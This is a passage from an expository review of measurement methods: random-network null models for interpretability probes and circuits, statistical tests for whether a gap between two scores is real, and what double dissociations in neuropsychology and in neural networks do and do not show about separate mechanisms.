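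The probing score doesn't follow this pattern and is highest in the table for the completely frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will be related to a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of autoencoders in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of autoencoder also train all three baselines and report the gap for each score separately.

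### Testing against many random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of places they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the case to describe what can go wrong when researchers explain neural networks. It distinguishes four kinds of failure:

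- *Estimation error*: the result depends on chance, for example on the random seed or on testing many things without correction.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *A mismatch between the measurement and the claim*: a probe reads a concept from the internal state, for instance, and the researcher concludes that the network computes it.

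Comparison with a random network mainly helps with the last of these. An appendix to the paper turns it into a statistical test:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record its score.
2. Make *B* random versions of the network, run the same method on each, and record those scores.
3. Calculate *p* = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) ÷ (*B* + 1).

If 3 of 100 random versions match or beat the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 versions, *p* can fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, since its smallest possible value is 1/21.

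The paper applies the test to probes on BERT. A probe at each layer predicted whether a film review was positive from the internal state averaged over the text. Every probe did far better than guessing, but BERT did not differ significantly from its 100 random versions at any layer. At the 0.05 threshold, that means at least five random networks did at least as well as BERT at each layer. This is plausible because the average still carries information about which words the text contains, and words like "awful" are often enough to tell whether a review is positive.

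For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. According to the paper, the other layers may still contain the information, much of which is already available from the embeddings. The test measures what training adds beyond a random network, so a layer can fail it and still be useful for identifying parts of speech.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also claims that no false discovery of this kind can remain if the null model has fully random weights. This claim is too strong, because at a threshold of 0.05, up to 5 per cent of null cases still pass the test by chance.

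### Choosing the null model

Researchers have to decide which parts of a trained model to randomize and which to keep, and the choice can change the conclusion. The third experiment in the same paper used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the internal state of Pythia-160M. Other researchers had taken success at this task as a sign that a language model contains a map of the world. The null model had random layers but kept the trained embeddings.

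The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers explained slightly more than the embeddings, and by the final layer they were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. So the later layers add something, but much of the map was already in the embeddings. If the researchers had also randomized the embeddings, the gap would probably have been much larger, and they might have credited all of it to the later layers.

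The main comparisons in this area answer different questions:

| Null model | What it leaves in place | What a clear gap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary label for each word | The trained network and the probe | The probe did more than memorise words |
| All weights random | The text and the architecture | Training made a difference |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the model knows about single words | The later layers made a difference |
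| Trained network, new noise for each word | The trained weights | The score depends on consistent input |
| Part of the autoencoder frozen | The trained language model | Learning that part made a difference |

The noise control that Heap and colleagues used is easy to beat, since even random networks score higher on interpretability, but it is useful for checking that the score can be low. A null model can also retain information about the trained model. The frozen decoder that scored 0.692 on probing used random directions drawn to match the covariance of Gemma's activations. Directions drawn uniformly scored 0.669.

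### Circuits with more than one answer

Methods based on interventions, which test what a network does when researchers change it, may not be safer than probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, who searched small networks exhaustively for circuits, the parts that can do a task on their own. They found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. The paper defines its statistical test for any method, including circuit search, but tries it only on probes, so its case about circuits depends on such earlier work and on a worked example.

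In the example, the input *X* is 0 or 1. Two units, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers look for a circuit by setting every unit outside it to 0 and checking whether the output is still right. *A* alone, *B* alone, and the two together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't narrow the choice to one, because *A* and *B* are equally small. Redundancy like this is also one reason a model's performance may drop only slightly when researchers ablate a component.

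A random null model could show that a circuit fits better than chance, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because the circuit with only *A* and the circuit with only *B* would both pass. Researchers can solve it by forcing each unit in turn to be 1. When they force *A*, the network's output is always 1, but the circuit with only *B* wrongly predicts 0 when *X* is 0. Forcing *B* likewise refutes the circuit with only *A*. Only the circuit with both units makes the right prediction every time.

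*Causal abstraction* uses such interventions more generally. Researchers match parts of a network to the steps of a simple algorithm, replace a part's value with its value from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper reports that this method can also produce explanations for random networks. The function matching the network to the algorithm can be so flexible that it computes much of the algorithm itself, just as a powerful probe can memorise arbitrary labels. Choosing interventions is also harder in a large network than in the example with two units, where it's obvious which values to force. A second path may be active only for some inputs, so researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

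## Deciding whether an observed gap is real

A dissociation test often produces two scores, such as 80 per cent in reading and 70 per cent in arithmetic. The model may really be better at reading, but luck, an unreliable test or the choice of scale could also have produced the gap. Neuropsychologists have the same problem with patients and have developed stricter criteria than "high on one task, low on the other".

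### Chance and unreliable tests

Suppose each of the two scores comes from 100 items. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.061

or about 6 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 10-point gap therefore runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the model might do equally well on larger sets of similar items.

A test is unreliable if the same person or model gets different scores on different occasions. A language model's score can change because its output is partly random, or because somebody rewords the prompt. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues warn in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (2003) that unreliable tests correlate less with each other, which makes spurious dissociations more likely. If noise accounts for 30 per cent of the variance in each of two tests of exactly the same ability, the tests correlate at only 0.7,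 and any gap between their scores is due to noise.

If researchers search 50 models for one that does well on the first test and badly on the second, and another that does the reverse, they will probably find such a pair. They should retest the pair on new items before drawing a conclusion.

### Ceilings and floors

A test so easy that nearly every model gets full marks can't show which model is better. Very hard tests have the same problem at the bottom of the scale. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that scores 30 per cent can lose only 5 points before it is guessing. If an ablation lowers its score by 5 points on that test and by 30 points on an easier one, the smaller drop doesn't show that the ablation spared the ability the hard test measures.

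Ceiling effects can also create an apparent gap. Suppose healthy people name an average of 98 per cent of pictures of tools, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 80 per cent of pictures of animals, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A patient who names 95 per cent of the tools and 70 per cent of the animals is 3 standard deviations below average for tools but only 1 below for animals. The patient therefore seems to have a special problem with tools, despite naming nearly all of them.

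*Illusions of Normality* reviews reports of patients who have more trouble naming living things than non-living things, or the reverse. The overwhelming majority of these reports had no control data or used unsuitable controls, such as people whose scores were at ceiling. According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone has convincingly demonstrated a double dissociation of this kind, though the paper doesn't claim to show that the deficits themselves don't exist.

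### A gap that depends on the scale

Even with perfectly precise scores, a gap may depend on how researchers measure it. In this invented example, they ablate part of a model and count correct answers to open questions, which the model can't easily guess:

| | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 80% | 20% |
| After ablation | 40% | 10% |

Reading falls by 40 points and arithmetic by only 10, so the ablation seems to affect mainly reading. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives:

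| | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 6.32 | 4.32 |
| After ablation | 5.32 | 3.32 |

Both scores now fall by exactly 1, because both had halved. The logarithm is a *monotone* rescaling, meaning it keeps all the scores in the same order. The conclusion that reading suffered more holds only if a point of accuracy represents the same amount of ability everywhere on both tests, which nobody has shown.

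A crossed pattern is safer because it survives any monotone rescaling of the scores, even a different one for each test. If model A scores 80 on reading and 40 on arithmetic, and model B scores 40 and 80, A stays ahead on reading and B on arithmetic after rescaling. This is another reason to prefer double dissociations, although a resource artefact, in which two tasks depend to different degrees on one shared resource, can still produce one. Dividing by a reference drop, as *LexFlip* does in its margin fraction, corrects for different units but not for a scale on which some points are worth more than others.

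### Requiring a significant difference

By the conventional criteria, a patient has a dissociation if one score is below the normal range and the other is within it. If the normal range ends 1.65 standard deviations below the average, a patient at −1.7 on one task and −1.6 on the other qualifies, although the two scores are almost the same.

*Wanted* (Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, 2003) therefore requires a significant difference between the patient's scores on Task X and Task Y, in addition to a deficit on X and a score within normal limits on Y.

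Crawford and Garthwaite (2006), in *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, simulated patients with exactly equal deficits on two tasks. Under the conventional criteria, up to 55.1 per cent of them appeared to have a dissociation. This figure includes *strong* dissociations, in which a patient is impaired on both tasks but much more so on one. Rates this high are possible because a patient whose true score on both tasks is exactly at the cut-off will get measured scores on opposite sides of it half the time, if the errors on the two tasks are independent.

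When the two tasks use different scales, researchers can compare them with the *standardised difference*:

z_D = (z_X − z_Y) ÷ √(2 − 2*r*)

Here z_X and z_Y are the patient's scores in standard deviations from the control average, and *r* is the correlation between the tasks among the controls. The denominator is the standard deviation of the gap between two such scores, so z_D measures how unusual the patient's gap would be in a healthy person.

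Take a patient with scores of −2.2 and −0.8, a gap of 1.4:

| Correlation | √(2 − 2*r*) | z_D | Healthy people with a gap at least this large, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.26 | −1.11 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | −2.21 | 2.7% |

The patient meets the conventional criteria however strongly the tasks correlate. But if the correlation is 0.2, more than a quarter of healthy people have a gap this large. The gap is unusual only if the correlation is high, such as 0.8.

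The formula assumes that researchers know the true averages, standard deviations and correlation in the healthy population. With a small control sample they have only estimates, so the formula makes gaps look more unusual than they are. Rittmo and McIntosh describe the usual correction, the *revised standardised difference test*, in *The R package singcar*. In simulations, its false-positive rate was barely above the chosen level even with five controls. But it works badly for patients with very severe deficits on both tasks. For scores 8 standard deviations from the average, it found a false dissociation in up to 35 per cent of cases. This is one reason its designers also developed Bayesian tests.

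### Taking the correlation into account

Bates and colleagues also use the correlation, but they take it from a large group of patients instead of healthy people. They plot everybody's scores on the two tests and draw an ellipse that should contain, say, 95 per cent of the group. A patient outside the ellipse has an unusual combination of scores. If both scores follow a normal distribution, the rule for being outside is

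(z_X² − 2*r* z_X z_Y + z_Y²) ÷ (1 − *r*²) > 5.99

In their example, one of two men, Fred and Charlie, is "very unusual". Suppose Charlie scores 2 on both tests and Fred scores 0.8 and −0.4. If the tests are unrelated, the left side is 8 for Charlie and 0.8 for Fred, so Charlie is the unusual one. If the tests correlate at 0.9, the left side is 4.2 for Charlie and 7.2 for Fred, so Fred is the unusual one. Both of Fred's scores are close to average, but when tests correlate this strongly, people who are above average on one are rarely that far below average on the other.

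The method was applied to patients in a hospital in Rome. Some took language tests, and others took tests for neglect, a failure to notice things on one side.

| Tests | Correlation | Above average on one, below on the other | Outside the 90% ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects and naming actions | 0.84 | 13% | 6% |
| Neglect: visual illusion and crossing out lines | 0.60 | 27% | 7% |
| Understanding and repeating sentences | 0.35 | 35% | 5% |
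| Neglect: visual illusion and personal neglect | 0.21 | 43% | 8% |

If the tests in a pair were independent, half the patients would be above average on one and below average on the other. For naming objects and actions, that would be about 79 of 157 patients, but only 20 had this pattern. Ten patients were outside the ellipse, but none was a full standard deviation above average on one test and a full standard deviation below on the other, so a researcher who required that gap would have found no dissociations.

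The share with one score above average and one below depends mostly on the correlation between the two scores. The two neglect tests in the second row were designed to detect the same deficit, while researchers expect the two kinds of naming to dissociate, yet the share was twice as high for the neglect tests.

By design, a 90 per cent ellipse leaves out about 10 per cent of any group with normally distributed scores. The patients outside it are worth studying further, but their existence alone is not evidence of separate mechanisms. If the group includes many patients with real dissociations, they lower the correlation and widen the ellipse, which makes them more likely to fall inside it.

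### Limits on power

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect. McIntosh (2021) argues in *The problem of power in single-case neuropsychology* that researchers have worried much more about false positives than about low power, and that comparisons of one patient with controls have hard upper limits on power.

A test can miss a real deficit because researchers seldom know how a patient would have scored before the injury. Suppose an injury lowers a patient's score by 2 standard deviations, and the test counts a score as a deficit if it is below −1.645, the cutoff for the lowest 5 per cent of healthy people. A patient who was average before the injury now scores −2 and is detected, but one who started 1 standard deviation above average scores −1 and looks normal. The test detects only patients who started below +0.355, about 64 per cent of all patients.

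Adding controls improves the estimate of the normal range but doesn't narrow the range itself. Rittmo and McIntosh calculate that a test with 15 controls has 58 per cent power to detect a deficit of this size, and that each further control adds less than half a percentage point. The test misses the other 42 per cent of patients with such a deficit because their scores look normal. A normal score on the second task is therefore weak evidence that an injury has spared the ability the task measures.

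Tests for a difference between a patient's scores on two tasks can also have low power. In one example, with 15 controls and a correlation of 0.5 between the tasks, the power is about 60 per cent for a patient whose expected scores are 2 standard deviations below average on one task and half a standard deviation above on the other. A double dissociation needs two patients, and if the test has an independent 60 per cent chance of detecting each patient's difference, a study will detect both only 36 per cent of the time.

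*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* proposes dropping the requirement of a deficit and relying only on a significant difference between the tasks. Simulations show that this increases power. This is a reasonable way to show that two measures dissociate, but it isn't enough to establish a false pass, which also requires the capability to be absent. A model can be much better at reading than at arithmetic and still be good at both.

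*Maximising the power of comparing single cases* (2007) proposes retesting the patient to increase statistical power. Retesting is easier with AI models because researchers can run them many times. In an ablation study, they also know the model's score before the damage, so the 64 per cent limit doesn't apply.

### Controls for a metric

In a test of a metric, the control sample shows how large a gap to expect when there is no dissociation. For an ablation, the control sample can be a set of random ablations. For an edit that changes the meaning, it can be paraphrases that change the same number of words as the edit. For a claim that one model's reading score is out of line with its other scores, it is a group of models given the same tests.

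The longest-answer program needs no control sample because it clearly can't read. The only statistical uncertainty is whether it would also reach the pass mark on new items of the same kind.

When other models are the controls, their general ability affects whether a gap looks unusual. Bates and colleagues note that a severe brain injury tends to lower all of a patient's scores together. Similarly, smaller models tend to score lower across benchmarks. If the controls range from tiny models to the largest ones, their scores may vary so widely that a 10-point gap looks small, even though it would be remarkable among models of similar ability.

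Models from one family are also not independent. They share training data and methods, and often a base model, so they tend to have the same gaps. For families of equal size, the effective number of models is roughly

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of models, *m* is the number per family and ρ is the correlation between the gaps of two models in a family. With 50 models in five families of ten and ρ = 0.8, this is 50/8.2, or about 6. Researchers can use one model from each family, or keep families together when they resample the data to estimate uncertainty. With only five families, the answer will be imprecise either way.

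### Comparing item by item

When a model answers the same items under two conditions, such as before and after an ablation, researchers should compare its answers item by item. Suppose its score on 500 items falls from 85 to 81 per cent. Treating the two scores as separate samples would give a standard error of 2.4 points, so the 4-point drop would not be significant.

But suppose that 30 answers went from right to wrong, 10 went from wrong to right, and the other 460 stayed the same. The standard error of the drop is then

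√(30 + 10 − 20² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 ≈ 0.0125

or about 1.3 points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5 points. The comparison is more precise because it removes the differences in difficulty between items. The advantage depends on most answers staying the same. If 80 had gone from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, the drop would still be 4 points, but its standard error would be 2.4 points again.

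Test items aren't always independent. If ten questions share a passage, or many edits follow one template, the passage or template is the better unit of analysis. Items on a reading test can't be paired with items on an arithmetic test, because the two tests have different items. Results from one model, however many items it answers, don't show that other models have the same gap.

### When the gap is not significant

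Suppose an ablation lowers reading by 6 points and arithmetic by 4, each with a standard error of 2.5. The reading loss is significant and the arithmetic loss isn't. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the ablation affects only reading, because the losses differ by only 2 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 if they are independent. Crawford and colleagues wanted to prevent this mistake by requiring a significant difference between the two scores.

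We also can't conclude that the two losses are the same. The interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 9 points, so the loss in reading may be much larger.

To show that two scores agree, researchers have to decide in advance the largest gap that would not matter, for example 3 points. They can then claim agreement if the whole confidence interval lies between −3 and 3. An interval from −0.5 to 2.5 supports agreement even though the measured gap is 1 point. An interval from −5 to 7 has the same midpoint but is too wide to show whether the scores agree.

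Showing that two scores agree usually takes many items. If 10 per cent of a model's answers change between two conditions, with as many improving as getting worse, the measured gap is exactly zero. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is about ±2.8 points with 500 items and about ±6.2 with 100, so 100 items are too few to show that the scores agree to within 3 points.

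## What a double dissociation does and does not show about mechanisms

Suppose two patients have opposite deficits on two tasks, and neither chance nor the choice of scale explains the gaps. Neuropsychologists usually conclude that the tasks depend on separate parts of the mind and that each patient has damage to a different one. This conclusion relies on assumptions about minds and injuries. Even if those assumptions are true, other explanations can fit the same scores.

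### Three assumptions

Davies describes three assumptions that cognitive neuropsychologists make when they use injured people to study healthy minds:

- *Modularity*: the mind consists of components that work somewhat independently, like the parts of a stereo system.
- *Transparency*: an injury can weaken or remove components, but it doesn't create new ones or reorganise the rest.
- *Universality*: all healthy people have the same components, connected in the same way.

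The argument from HM and KF depends on all three assumptions. KF had his accident eleven years before the tests, so if injured brains could build new components, he might have learned word lists through a route that healthy people lack. If healthy people differed in how their memory is organised, KF's might have been unusual before the accident, and we couldn't generalise from him to other people. And if memory had no separate components, an injury couldn't remove one and leave the others.

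Under the transparency assumption, a patient may still learn to do a task in a new way with components that survived the injury, and may even reach a normal score.

Researchers can satisfy universality exactly by ablating different parts of two copies of the same AI model, but universality may not hold between two different models. Ablation also leaves the remaining weights unchanged, although later components may compensate for the loss.

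### One resource, two patients

Rare words are harder to read than common ones, so a patient who can read only common words probably hasn't lost a special component for rare words. Tim Shallice called this kind of dissociation a *resource artefact*. Both tasks use the same resource, and when damage reduces it, performance falls more on one task than on the other. This explanation requires only that losing some of the resource never improves a score.

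Shallice showed that a single resource can also produce opposite deficits in two patients. Suppose they have these scores:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B | 10 | 30 |

Patient A does better on Task I than on Task II, and patient B does the reverse. This is a *within-patient reversal*, and many people would call it a double dissociation. But A is better than B on both tasks, so the patients may differ only in how much of the resource they have left:

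| Resource left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 95 | 70 |
| 30% | 10 | 30 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Scores on Task II fall steadily with damage, while scores on Task I hold up under moderate damage and then collapse. If A has 70 per cent of the resource left and B has 30 per cent, one mechanism explains all four scores.

A disease that spreads through the brain could produce a double dissociation if the two patients were at different stages. *Modeling Double Dissociation using Widespread, Progressive Damage* discusses a double dissociation that arose without a local injury in two people with Alzheimer's disease, one of whom had a deficit for natural kinds.

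Now suppose the Task II scores are reversed, so that A scores 30 and B scores 70. This is a *between-patient cross-over*, because A is better than B on Task I but worse on Task II. The Task I scores imply that A has more of the resource left, but the Task II scores imply that B does. Both can't be true, so a single resource can't explain this pattern.

HM and KF show a cross-over because HM had the longer digit span and KF was much better at learning. The patients that Bormann and colleagues studied also show a cross-over, so their result counts against a single-resource explanation even though HS's digit span was below normal.

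The textbook definition of a double dissociation doesn't guarantee a significant cross-over. Patient A's score on Task II may be just below the cutoff for normal performance and patient B's just above it, a difference that could be due to chance. Davies therefore considers a significant cross-over more important than whether the better scores are normal.

### Prawns, javelins and fruit

A cross-over rules out a single shared resource, but it doesn't show that the tasks depend on separate systems. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) gives three examples, each showing that a different conclusion doesn't follow.

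People digest prawns and peanuts with the same system, apart from some subtle chemical differences. Yet one person can be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. This double dissociation does not show that people digest the two foods with separate systems. Two tasks can dissociate completely even if they share nearly all their components. The example is still consistent with a weaker conclusion, that each task has at least some small component of its own.

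The second example also shows that this conclusion does not follow. One athlete has blisters from throwing the javelin but can still put the shot, while another has blisters from putting the shot but can still throw the javelin. Both events use the whole hand, but they press on different parts of the skin. Similarly, two components of the mind may each contribute to both tasks, with one mattering more to Task I and the other to Task II. Partial damage to each will then produce a cross-over.

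In the third example, a person normally writes on a blackboard and picks fruit while standing and using the right hand. If the right hand is injured, the person can't write but can pick fruit with the left. If the legs are injured, the person can write from a chair but can't pick fruit. The two tasks normally use the same parts of the body to the same degree, and they dissociate only because they have different backups. Transparency doesn't exclude this explanation, because the left hand was there before the injury.

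Some systems that dissociate have no separate components. Davies repeats Shallice's example of people with blind patches in their field of vision. One person might see perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another might have the opposite problem. Yet the brain cells that respond to these two places are parts of one continuous map.

### Networks that dissociate when damaged

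Chater's examples show what is possible, but not whether anything similar happens in a system that processes language. Researchers have studied this by damaging small neural networks.

The best-known case concerns reading concrete words, such as "bed", and abstract words, such as "loss". One patient, CAV, read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete words correctly, while another, PW, read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete words correctly. A natural explanation for this crossover is that the mind has separate components for the two kinds of word.

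David Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, produced both deficits in a network that had no such components. The network learned to pronounce 40 written words by first working out their meanings. Forward connections produced a rough version of a word's meaning from its letters, and recurrent connections to and from a set of "clean-up" units refined that meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they benefited more from the clean-up units and depended on them more, while abstract words depended more on the forward connections.

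Removing 20 per cent of the forward connections mainly harmed the network's performance on abstract words, and removing 70 per cent of the recurrent connections mainly harmed its performance on concrete ones. Yet the network used both sets of connections for every word. The two sets correspond to the two patches of skin in the javelin example.

John Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), accepts Plaut's results but disputes their interpretation. The two sets of connections do different jobs, so he thinks the only disagreement is about whether to call them modules, and he recommends avoiding the word. This is reasonable, but the natural explanation of CAV and PW still fails, because even if the clean-up units are a module, they aren't a module for concrete words.

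Bullinaria also warns about networks that are too small. If a network has few units, each one matters so much that it acts as a module, and removing it can impair performance on almost any kind of item. In a larger network, he and Chater found that these effects disappeared and only single dissociations remained, with regular items surviving more damage than irregular ones. Words that follow a common pattern are better learned and harder to lose because learning one helps with the others. Learning to read "dint", for example, also helps a network read "tint", whereas learning "pint" makes it worse at "tint".

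But even he concedes that, as an exception, a large network with no modules can produce a valid, strong double dissociation. This can happen when irregular items that occur often in training outlast regular items that occur rarely, because frequent practice makes up for irregularity.

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tested whether Plaut's result needs a network as complicated as his. Their network had only letter units, meaning units, connections from letter units to meaning units, and recurrent connections among the meaning units. They trained ten versions on 80 words and made ten copies of each, for 100 simulated patients. They then removed between 10 and 80 per cent of one set of connections at random.

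Damage to the letter-to-meaning connections made most networks worse at abstract words than at concrete words, but at every level of damage some networks showed the opposite pattern. Both deficits therefore arose from damage to the same part of the network. Damage to the recurrent connections impaired performance on concrete words more in nearly every case.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Malharin and colleagues counted any network with a larger error on concrete words as having a concrete deficit, even if the difference was not significant. The letter-to-meaning result may also be an example of Bullinaria's problem with small networks. Each word activates at most four letter units, so removing one connection can take away about a quarter of the letter input to a meaning unit. Chance would then strongly influence which words suffer.

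The recurrent result has a different problem. The researchers measured error as the distance between the correct pattern of features and the network's output. If a network activated no features, its error would be the square root of the number of features in the word, which is 4 for a concrete word with 16 features and 2 for an abstract word with 4. The network would appear to have a concrete deficit even though it had lost both words entirely.

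Two kinds of harm can also produce opposite deficits in a single network. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a network to form the past tense of regular (“liked”) and irregular English verbs. In one condition, they removed 80 per cent of the network's connections before training. In another, they kept all the connections but often hid the regular ending in the training examples, as if the learner couldn't hear it.

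| Condition | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections removed | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending hidden 60% of the time | 38% | 97% |

The scores cross over, but the network has no separate parts for regular and irregular verbs. McClelland and Lupyan don't claim the simulation is a realistic model of any child. The simulation matters for AI because it shows that a gap in the training data can produce the same kind of profile as a missing mechanism.

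### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that researchers should look for a different pattern, which they call a *reversed association*. In this pattern, the scores on two tasks rise together between one pair of conditions, patients or models, but move in opposite directions between another pair.

The extra finding matters when more of a resource helps one task and harms the other. Take a model's caution as an example. A more cautious model declines more harmful requests but answers fewer harmless ones. Suppose three models have these scores:

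| Model | Harmful requests declined | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 80% |
| C | 95% | 85% |

Models A and B may cross over only because A is more cautious. Model C declines more harmful requests than A, so if the two differed only in caution, C would answer fewer harmless requests. It answers more than twice as many, so it must differ from A in something other than caution, perhaps the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

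A reversed association rules out a single process if each score only rises or only falls as that process gets stronger. One score can rise while the other falls. But if the score on one task were highest at a moderate level of caution, differences in caution alone could produce a reversed association.

Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, examine what else a reversed association shows. Dunn and Kirsner had claimed that the two processes must be independent of each other. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in which the score on one task is the sum of two processes, *p*₁ + *p*₂, and the second depends entirely on the first:

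*p*₂ = −*p*₁²

The score is then *p*₁ − *p*₁², which rises until *p*₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on another task rises steadily with *p*₁, the two scores first rise together and then move in opposite directions. This is a reversed association, even though the second process can be calculated from the first. A reversed association therefore shows that more than one process is at work, but not that the processes are independent or that each task has its own process.

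### Inference to the best explanation

Davies argues that neuropsychologists, like other scientists, infer whatever best explains the evidence and can change their minds when somebody finds a better explanation. On this view, these networks don't refute the neuropsychologists' method, because they never treated a double dissociation as proof of separate modules. Lawrence Weiskrantz wrote as early as 1968 that a double dissociation does not logically entail the conclusion people draw from it.

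Researchers sometimes inferred separate systems too readily. Shallice complained in 1988 that people had begun to treat such explanations as "almost having the force of a logical inference". But Davies is right that the argument can be useful without having that force.

He expresses the value of a double dissociation (DD) as a likelihood ratio, the same calculation that applies to passing or failing a test:

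odds of two routes after DD = odds before × (probability of DD with two routes ÷ probability of DD with one route)

For the last probability he uses an experiment by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow. They trained a single-route network to form plurals and past tenses, then damaged it in 13,720 different ways, each time removing a random 1 per cent of the connections. In 126 of the damaged networks, regular verbs kept at least 95 per cent of their original accuracy and irregular verbs fell to half or less. One network showed the reverse. The chance that two randomly chosen networks form a double dissociation is therefore

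2 × (126 ÷ 13,720) × (1 ÷ 13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

Suppose a two-route network had a 13 in a million chance of producing a double dissociation. Observing one would then multiply the odds of the two-route theory by ten. If other evidence had made the single-route theory 20 times as probable as the two-route theory, it would still be twice as probable afterwards.

This calculation applies to two patients picked at random, but neuropsychologists look for striking cases. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, an earlier paper by Patrick Juola and Plunkett, describes the apparent double dissociations in a single-route network as the tails of a bell curve. Anyone who searched all 13,720 networks would have found a pair showing a double dissociation. The relevant probability is the chance of finding such a pair after a search. That chance may be high under both theories, so the evidence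 may hardly favour either.

Finding roughly equal numbers of patients with each deficit would favour separate modules more than finding one striking pair would. According to Plunkett and Bandelow, a single-route theory predicts an imbalance between the two deficits, and a theory with separate modules doesn't. In the single-route network, the common deficit was 126 times as frequent as the rare one.

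A single dissociation is sometimes enough to reject a theory. The patient WB could read 90 per cent of real words but not even simple made-up ones. Bullinaria reports that damaged single-route reading networks lose irregular words, as some other patients do, but don't reproduce WB's deficit. Chater grants that such a deficit can be a powerful constraint if whole classes of model can't produce it. KF's deficit counted against the hierarchical model of memory in the same way.

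### Which objections apply to metrics

Most of these objections concern the inference from opposite deficits to separate mechanisms. Refuting the claim that a pass shows the capability doesn't require that inference. If the longest-answer program passes the reading test, then a pass doesn't show that a system can read, even if reading and comparing lengths share components in other systems.

| Objection | Does it undermine a claim of a false pass? | Does it undermine a claim of separate mechanisms? |
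|---|---|---|
| One task is more fragile | No | Yes, unless the scores cross over |
| The tasks share nearly all their components | No | Yes |
| Shared components matter to different degrees | No | Yes |
| A backup took over | Yes, if the only evidence that the capability is absent is an ablation | Yes |
| Only a rare case shows the pattern | No, but ordinary systems may pass honestly | Yes |

The backup objection applies to both kinds of claim, because a model that still passes the reading test after an ablation may have other parts that took over the reading.

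The same objections apply to the conclusion that two benchmarks measure separate abilities. Suppose one model beats another on reading but loses to it on arithmetic. A single shared resource can't explain this if more of it always goes with higher scores on both tests. But the two models may have the same mechanisms and different training data, as in McClelland and Lupyan's simulation. The scores do support the more modest conclusion that neither benchmark can replace the other, which is often all a user needs.

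The crossed deficits that Han and colleagues found by ablating neurons are good evidence against a single shared resource. But the researchers removed only 0.1 per cent of the neurons at a time, and the remaining 99.9 per cent could include a large system that serves every task. Their results therefore support specialised neurons more strongly than separate systems, or modules, for language and reasoning.

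*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* makes a stronger claim, that its ablations isolate "discrete circuits governing distinct language functions". Plaut's network shows why specific deficits aren't enough to establish this. One way to test the claim is to remove more and more of a supposed grammar circuit. The model should keep its other abilities even when the whole circuit is gone if the circuit serves only grammar, but they should eventually fail too if they also depend on it. In Plaut's network, for example, removing all the forward connections would stop it from reading any word, concrete or abstract. If the other abilities survive, that would be strong evidence that the circuit serves only grammar, but not proof, because backup components could have taken over its other functions.

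Researchers also need to compare ablations that do similar amounts of damage. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablates one part of a language model at a time and measures the effects on comprehension and production. It controls for how much each ablation changes the model's next-token predictions, which makes it less likely that a difference in severity will be mistaken for a difference in function. The paper nevertheless withdraws its index of which ability an ablation harmed more, because the result depended on the scale. It also withdraws a measure of how closely the two abilities were linked, because the two scores shared a term that explained the link.

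A newer method uses models to draw conclusions about people. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compares the errors of a model known to lack a component with those of patients. For instance, the paper proposes comparing text-only models with models trained on speech to find out whether people have separate reading routes for spelling and sound. This avoids having to find the right part to ablate, but it needs a stronger version of universality, because the model and the human brain must organise the task in similar ways. A text-only model that reads well would show that reading is possible without sound, but not that people have a separate route that works without it.
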